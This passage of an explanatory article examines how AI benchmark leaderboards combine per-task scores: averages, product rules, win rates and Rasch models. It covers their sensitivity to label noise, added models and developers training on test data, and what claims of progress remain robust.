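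Average ranks avoid cycles but are unstable. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on each subject, ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. Adding the extra model changed the order of at least two of the original models in 44 of the 57 subjects. On High School World History, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, although Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15. Adding one model is a more realistic change than Zhang and Hardt's worst case, which can add dozens of specially chosen models at once.

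Results were mixed on two older collections that compare conventional machine learning classifiers. On OpenML, with accuracy and two measures of computing time, only four of 80 datasets met any of the sufficient conditions, but 40 had a transitive majority ranking and 61 had one classifier that beat all the others. On PMLB, with accuracy and two measures of robustness, 17 of 63 datasets met a condition and 51 had a transitive ranking. The conditions are clearly stricter than necessary, and a winner is easier to find than a full ranking.

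Pairwise majority thus avoids reversals but can produce cycles. Its ranking can also change with the choice of test questions. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions, the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6% of samples on average.

Gordienko and colleagues' theorems concern the ranking on a single subject, which is their most important limitation for multi-task benchmarks. MMLU still has 57 subject rankings to combine, and at that stage the tasks are the voters, as in Zhang and Hardt's analysis. Gordienko and colleagues combine them by choosing a representative ranking, similar to a median, but they don't prove that this step satisfies IIA. Their results show that Arrow's theorem need not prevent a stable ranking, but they don't show that real collections of tasks have the structure that allows one.

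### Combining scores without averaging them

The trade-off is easier to avoid for cardinal benchmarks. Subtracting the chance score p from Zhang and Hardt's noise formula, αs + (1 − α)p, leaves α(s − p), so noise multiplies every model's above-chance score on a task by the same number. If a benchmark multiplies these above-chance scores across tasks instead of averaging them, noise multiplies every model's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, gives the same ranking.

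In the earlier two-task example, A scored 90 and 60, B scored 80 and 65, and the chance score was 50. The products are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Above-chance scores before noise | 40 and 10 | 30 and 15 |
| Product before noise | 400 | 450 |
| Above-chance scores after noise | 16 and 10 | 12 and 15 |
| Product after noise | 160 | 180 |

Under the product rule, B leads both before and after the noise, whereas on a plain average the noise moved B from second place to first. If all scores are above chance, the product rule has zero sensitivity under Zhang and Hardt's definition for cardinal benchmarks, however diverse the tasks are. Adding models doesn't change the order either, because each model's product depends only on its own scores. The trade-off Zhang and Hardt measured on cardinal benchmarks therefore comes from averaging and doesn't apply to all cardinal rules.

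Computer engineers have long made a similar argument. Fleming and Wallace's *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) recommends the geometric mean for benchmark results that have been divided by those of a reference machine. Changing the reference machine multiplies all the results on a program by a constant, which can change how machines rank by arithmetic mean but not by geometric mean. A common objection is that a geometric mean of running times isn't proportional to the total time a user waits. The same problem applies to AI benchmarks, where a ranking can be stable without measuring what users care about.

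Weymark and Tsui (1997) proved a stronger result in welfare economics, in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*. They studied rules that give the same order when each person's utilities are multiplied by a separate positive number. Label noise rescales each task's above-chance scores in the same way. If all utilities are positive, the only such rules that are continuous and Pareto efficient are weighted products, which raise each person's utility to a fixed power before multiplying. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes in utility can't cause abrupt jumps in the order. The geometric mean is the weighted product with equal powers.

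### The costs of the product rule

The product rule requires knowing the chance score. This score cancels out of an average, but in the example it determines which model wins under the product rule. B leads if chance is 50, the models tie if it is 40, and A leads if it is zero. Multiplying the raw scores doesn't help, because the noise would then turn A's lead of 5,400 to 5,200 into a deficit of 3,960 to 4,030. Chance is easy to calculate for a multiple-choice test but much less clear for a metric such as BLEU.

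The product rule fails when scores are at or below chance. One score at chance makes the whole product zero, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a model 5 points below chance on two tasks would beat a model 4 points above chance on both. No adjustment can fully repair this. Weymark and Tsui also proved, and Nebel (2023) proved more simply in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, that once negative utilities are possible, only a dictatorship meets the same conditions. For a benchmark, that means ranking the models by one task.

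Tasks on which models barely beat chance also have a large influence. Going from 1 to 2 points above chance on one task doubles the product, just as going from 20 to 40 does on another. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the first improvement could easily be luck. The product rule is immune to the expected effect of label noise, but it can amplify the random error in a finite test.

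### Why the zero point matters

Standardising scores doesn't require knowing the chance score. For each task, the benchmark subtracts the models' mean score from each model's score and divides by the standard deviation, then averages the results across tasks. Label noise shifts and shrinks all the scores on a task together, so the standardised scores stay the same. But they depend on which models are included. In the example, adding a third model that scores 50 on the first task and 60 on the second widens the spread on the first task, and B finishes ahead of A. If the third model scores 85 and 50 instead, A finishes ahead.

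Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem explains why this had to happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen replaced rankings with numerical welfare scores and restated IIA so that the order of two options depends only on their own scores. In 1970 he showed that the impossibility returns if both the zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. So numerical scores help only if some feature of the scale is meaningful. Standardising treats both the zero and the unit as arbitrary, and produces a ranking only by giving up IIA.

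The table applies these results to benchmarks. It shows which rules satisfy IIA and Pareto efficiency without a dictator, assuming universality adapted to scores.

| What is arbitrary on each task's scale | Rule that remains possible |
|---|---|
| The zero, with a common unit across tasks | Plain average |
| The unit, with all scores above a known zero | Product of above-chance scores |
| The unit, with some scores below zero | No continuous rule |
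| Both the zero and the unit | None |
| Everything except the order of the scores | None |

A plain average therefore assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to benchmarks, treats this as a demanding assumption, particularly when a benchmark combines performance with computational efficiency. The product rule assumes instead that doubling the above-chance score is worth the same on every task. Neither assumption follows from the scores themselves.

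The product rule also leaves the choice of weights open. Giving the first task in the example twice the weight of the second means squaring its above-chance scores, which puts A ahead by 16,000 to 13,500. A designer who considers that task more important would get a different winner from the same results, with no label noise and no added models. When each of two models does better on some tasks, their order depends on how much each task counts, even under a rule that is immune to noise.

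## What does the trade-off mean for leaderboards and for measuring AI progress?

Two well-known benchmarks have changed their ranking rules in opposite directions. HELM first used mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics, but its newer leaderboards average the scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024) classed MTEB, which tests numerical representations of text, as a cardinal benchmark, but it now uses the Borda count, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). Each rule can be manipulated in a different way.

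### Why HELM gave up win rates

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found HELM's mean win rate unreliable and easy to game. They analysed the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core tasks. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere's weaker Medium model.

Such reversals are likely because companies often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths. The largest version beats the smaller ones on nearly every task, while a rival model beats them on only some. Each smaller version on the leaderboard therefore adds more wins for the largest version than for the rival. The five-task reversal described earlier has this form if C is a slightly weaker version of B.

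A developer could also do this on purpose. Perlitz and colleagues describe entering many near-copies of a model, each with one extra mistake on every task. Each copy ranks just below the original, so it adds one win to the original's lead over a rival on every task where the original is ahead. It doesn't change the gap on the other tasks. With enough copies, a model can overtake any rival that it beats on at least one task. Copies have no effect on a plain average.

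The choice of tasks also affected the result. When Perlitz and colleagues resampled HELM's tasks at random, neighbouring models at the top changed order in 22% of cases. The figure fell to 14% when they counted HELM's 40 datasets separately instead of grouping them into 16 tasks. Even random resampling, a more ordinary change than Zhang and Hardt's worst case, leaves first place uncertain.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs HELM, switched from win rates to mean scores in March 2025 with a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. CRFM said it made the change because a win rate depends on which models are in the comparison and because small differences in score can reverse ranks. These reversals can happen because a lead of 0.1 points on a task counts as much as a lead of 20 points if no other model scores between the two. CRFM's later leaderboard, *HELM Arabic*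 (2025), also reports mean scores.

Averaging scores brings back the problem of comparing different units, which win rates had avoided. Four of the five tests in HELM Capabilities measure accuracy, but the fifth, WildBench, uses ratings from 1 to 10, which CRFM rescales to a range of 0 to 1. One rating point therefore counts as much as about 11 percentage points of accuracy, though nothing in the tests justifies treating the two as equal. CRFM may not revisit this choice, because HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

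### Which rule is hardest to game by training on the test?

In their new paper, Gordienko and colleagues consider a different kind of gaming, in which a developer trains a model on the benchmark's own data. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculate the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train it on for it to rank first, assuming it then gets a perfect score on those tasks.

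They applied this measure to HELM's results for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and to the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
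| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

So the mean win rate, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is the hardest rule to game in this way. To see why, suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and 100 models. On every task, the leader scores 80 and ranks first, while the target model scores 70 and ranks 40th.

- Under a plain average, the target is 100 points behind in total. Each perfect score gains 30 points, so four tasks are enough.
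- Under pairwise majority, five tasks are enough, because Gordienko and colleagues count a tie with the leader as success.
- Under the mean win rate, the target is 39 places behind on each task, or 390 in total. Training on one task moves it up 39 places and pushes the leader down one, which closes the gap by 40. It needs all ten tasks.

Averaging lets a perfect score on one task make up for deficits on several others. Under the mean win rate, first place on a task is worth the same however large the lead. Pairwise majority has a built-in limit, since a model that comes first on half the tasks cannot lose a majority to any rival. The table's medians for pairwise majority are exactly at that limit.

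The medians describe typical models, many of which are far from the top. Developers of strong models have more reason to cheat and need to train on fewer tasks to reach first place. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer could put three of the 22 models (14%) first under the average. Under both pairwise majority and the mean win rate, the figure was one model (5%), which must be the existing leader because it needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks were enough for 0.98% of models under the average, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority therefore does at least as well as the mean win rate against small attacks.

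Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the cheating developer. They assume that training never lowers the model's scores on other tasks and that no other model changes. In practice, leaked test data may help only partly and may harm performance elsewhere. Assuming perfect scores probably also exaggerates the difference between the rules. If training raised the model's score to 85 instead of 100 in the ten-task case, the model would need to train on seven tasks under the average and still ten under the mean win rate.

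They also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives little practical protection, because standard optimisation software solved the problem exactly on both benchmarks.

The study doesn't let the developer enter extra models, which Perlitz and colleagues found can distort win rates. The mean win rate is therefore hard to game by training on tasks but easy to game by adding near-copies of a model, and the reverse is true of the average. A leaderboard can limit near-copies by accepting only one model per developer. It could also calculate every model's win rate against a fixed set of reference models, so that new entries don't change the order of existing ones. But strong new models would tie once they beat every reference model on every task.

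### Which claims of progress are safe?

The trade-off matters most for comparisons between models released around the same time. If a new model beats an old one on every task, neither reweighting an average nor adding models to a win-rate ranking can reverse their order.

Stanford CRFM found something close to this pattern within model families on HELM Capabilities. Where it knew the models' sizes, larger models outscored smaller ones on every test, except that the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored below the 70-billion version on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Only a ranking that gave IFEval a great deal of weight could put the smaller Llama ahead, and no choice of weights could reverse the other pairs.

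Winning every task is a strict requirement on a large benchmark. If random error means the better model has a 95% chance of winning each task, independently of the others, it will win all of five tasks 77% of the time but all of 57 tasks only 5% of the time. So losing one or two tasks is weak evidence against progress.

A less strict test divides the new model's total lead on the tasks it wins by its total deficit on the tasks it loses. The ratio is how many times as much weight the losing tasks would need, relative to the others, to produce a tie. For example, if a model gains 20 points on each of four tests and loses 4 on a fifth, the ratio is 80/4 = 20. If it leads a contemporary by 3 points on each of three tests and trails by 4 on each of two, the ratio is 9/8, so 12.5% more weight on those two tests is enough for a tie.

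For the mean win rate, the corresponding figure is the number of models someone would have to add to reverse the order of two models. Each added model can reduce the lead by at most one win for every task on which the trailing model is ahead. If a new model leads an old one by 100 wins and loses to it on only one task, reversing them takes more than 100 additional models, all of which must rank between the two on that task. But when two models from the same period split the tasks almost evenly, adding one model can be enough.

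The top of the HELM Capabilities leaderboard in March 2025 was of the second kind. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean score of 0.679 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.674. Claude had the best scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test knowledge and scientific reasoning, while Gemini led overall mainly because of its score on Omni-MATH, a mathematics test. The difference in means adds up to about 0.025 over the five tests, so doubling the weight of any test on which Claude led Gemini by more than that would have put Claude first. It is safer to say that the two models had different strengths than to say that Gemini was better.

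You also can't tell from a robust ranking how much better one model is than another. If a model gains 30 points on one test and 2 on another, its average gain can be anywhere between 2 and 30 points, depending on how the tests are weighted. And if a developer trains a model on every task in the benchmark, the model could beat its predecessor on all of them without being better at anything else.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

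A composite index, which combines several benchmarks into a single number, has the same limits if it is a weighted average. Some indices use a statistical model instead of an explicit average. One example is the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Stanford CRFM added a method based on the Rasch model to HELM in June 2025, after testing it on 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions. If all the models answer the same questions, their estimated abilities rank them in the same order as their numbers of correct answers. CRFM found that the two rankings were identical on Civil Comments, one of its datasets. A single ability scale therefore still weights tests by their number of questions, so a test with 1,000 questions counts twice as much as one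 with 500.

The order of models can also depend on other models when each model answers different questions. CRFM's method saves money by choosing questions to suit each model's estimated ability. Two models' results can then be compared only by using the estimated difficulty of their questions, which is based on earlier models' answers. A different set of earlier models could reverse the order of two closely ranked models, much as adding a model can under the mean win rate.

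### Unequal preparation for the tests

Some of the differences between the tasks' rankings may come from how developers trained their models. A model trained on many questions similar to those in one test can do well on that test without being better in general. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed correcting for this by giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them.

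Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested each one on other questions from the same benchmark. The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

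This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If no models are tied, it determines the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order differently.

| | Direct testing | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 24% | 12% |
| NQ-Open against the others | 39% | 13% |
| Within language understanding | 23% | 13% |
| Between the two mathematics benchmarks | 23% | 8% |

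Equal preparation therefore removed about half of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unequal exposure to benchmark-related data creates "artificial diversity in rankings". They don't report Zhang and Hardt's sensitivity measure, but less disagreement between tasks should make an average more stable, because the minimum sensitivity derived earlier depends on how much the tasks' rankings differ.

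Zhang and colleagues found that a base model's ability to predict ordinary text, measured before any fine-tuning, had an average correlation of 0.78 with its ranking after fine-tuning. This is evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning created the agreement between benchmarks. But their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks agree more easily when models differ greatly in size. The results may not hold for today's leading models, which are much larger and often closer to one another in ability.

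The method also changes what a benchmark measures. Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that direct testing identifies the model that works best immediately, while testing after training identifies the one that adapts best to new data. Someone who plans to use a model without further training still needs direct results. The method can also be hard to apply because many benchmarks have no training questions and some companies don't easily allow others to fine-tune their models.

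The choice of training data can be a new source of instability. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. They propose training each model on one labelled example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the labelled example altered the result by less than 1%.

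With this method, specially trained reasoning models lost most of their advantage over their base models. In the original reports on one group of models, that advantage averaged about 27%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model, kept a lead. Wang and Heckel attribute much of the lost advantage to familiarity with the task, so a rising score can reflect better preparation more than better reasoning.

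Equal training could also reduce the incentive to prepare for particular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one of them could gain by changing only its own. Under mild conditions, a benchmark that tunes every model before testing has exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

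### What a benchmark can report

Per-task results are the most useful information for most readers because they show whether a new model beats an old one on every task or only on average. Perlitz and colleagues similarly advise designers to keep scores separate where possible.

A benchmark that publishes an overall ranking can also show how the order changes under other reasonable choices. If the ranking is based on average scores, the designer could double each task's weight in turn, then leave out each task in turn, and report each model's range of ranks. If it is based on win rates, the designer could remove each developer's models in turn to show how near-copies and smaller versions of the same model affect the ranking. Two models that swap places under these changes could share a rank.

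BenchBench, Zhang and Hardt's software, calculates diversity and sensitivity from a table of scores and a list of tasks, with separate functions for cardinal and ordinal benchmarks. Its documentation's claim that the trade-off applies to all multi-task benchmarks is too broad, because multiplying above-chance scores avoids the effect of label noise. Designers should publish both measures with the number of tasks and models and the limit on label noise, because a sensitivity of 0.5 is much less worrying under hundredfold changes in weight than under twofold changes.
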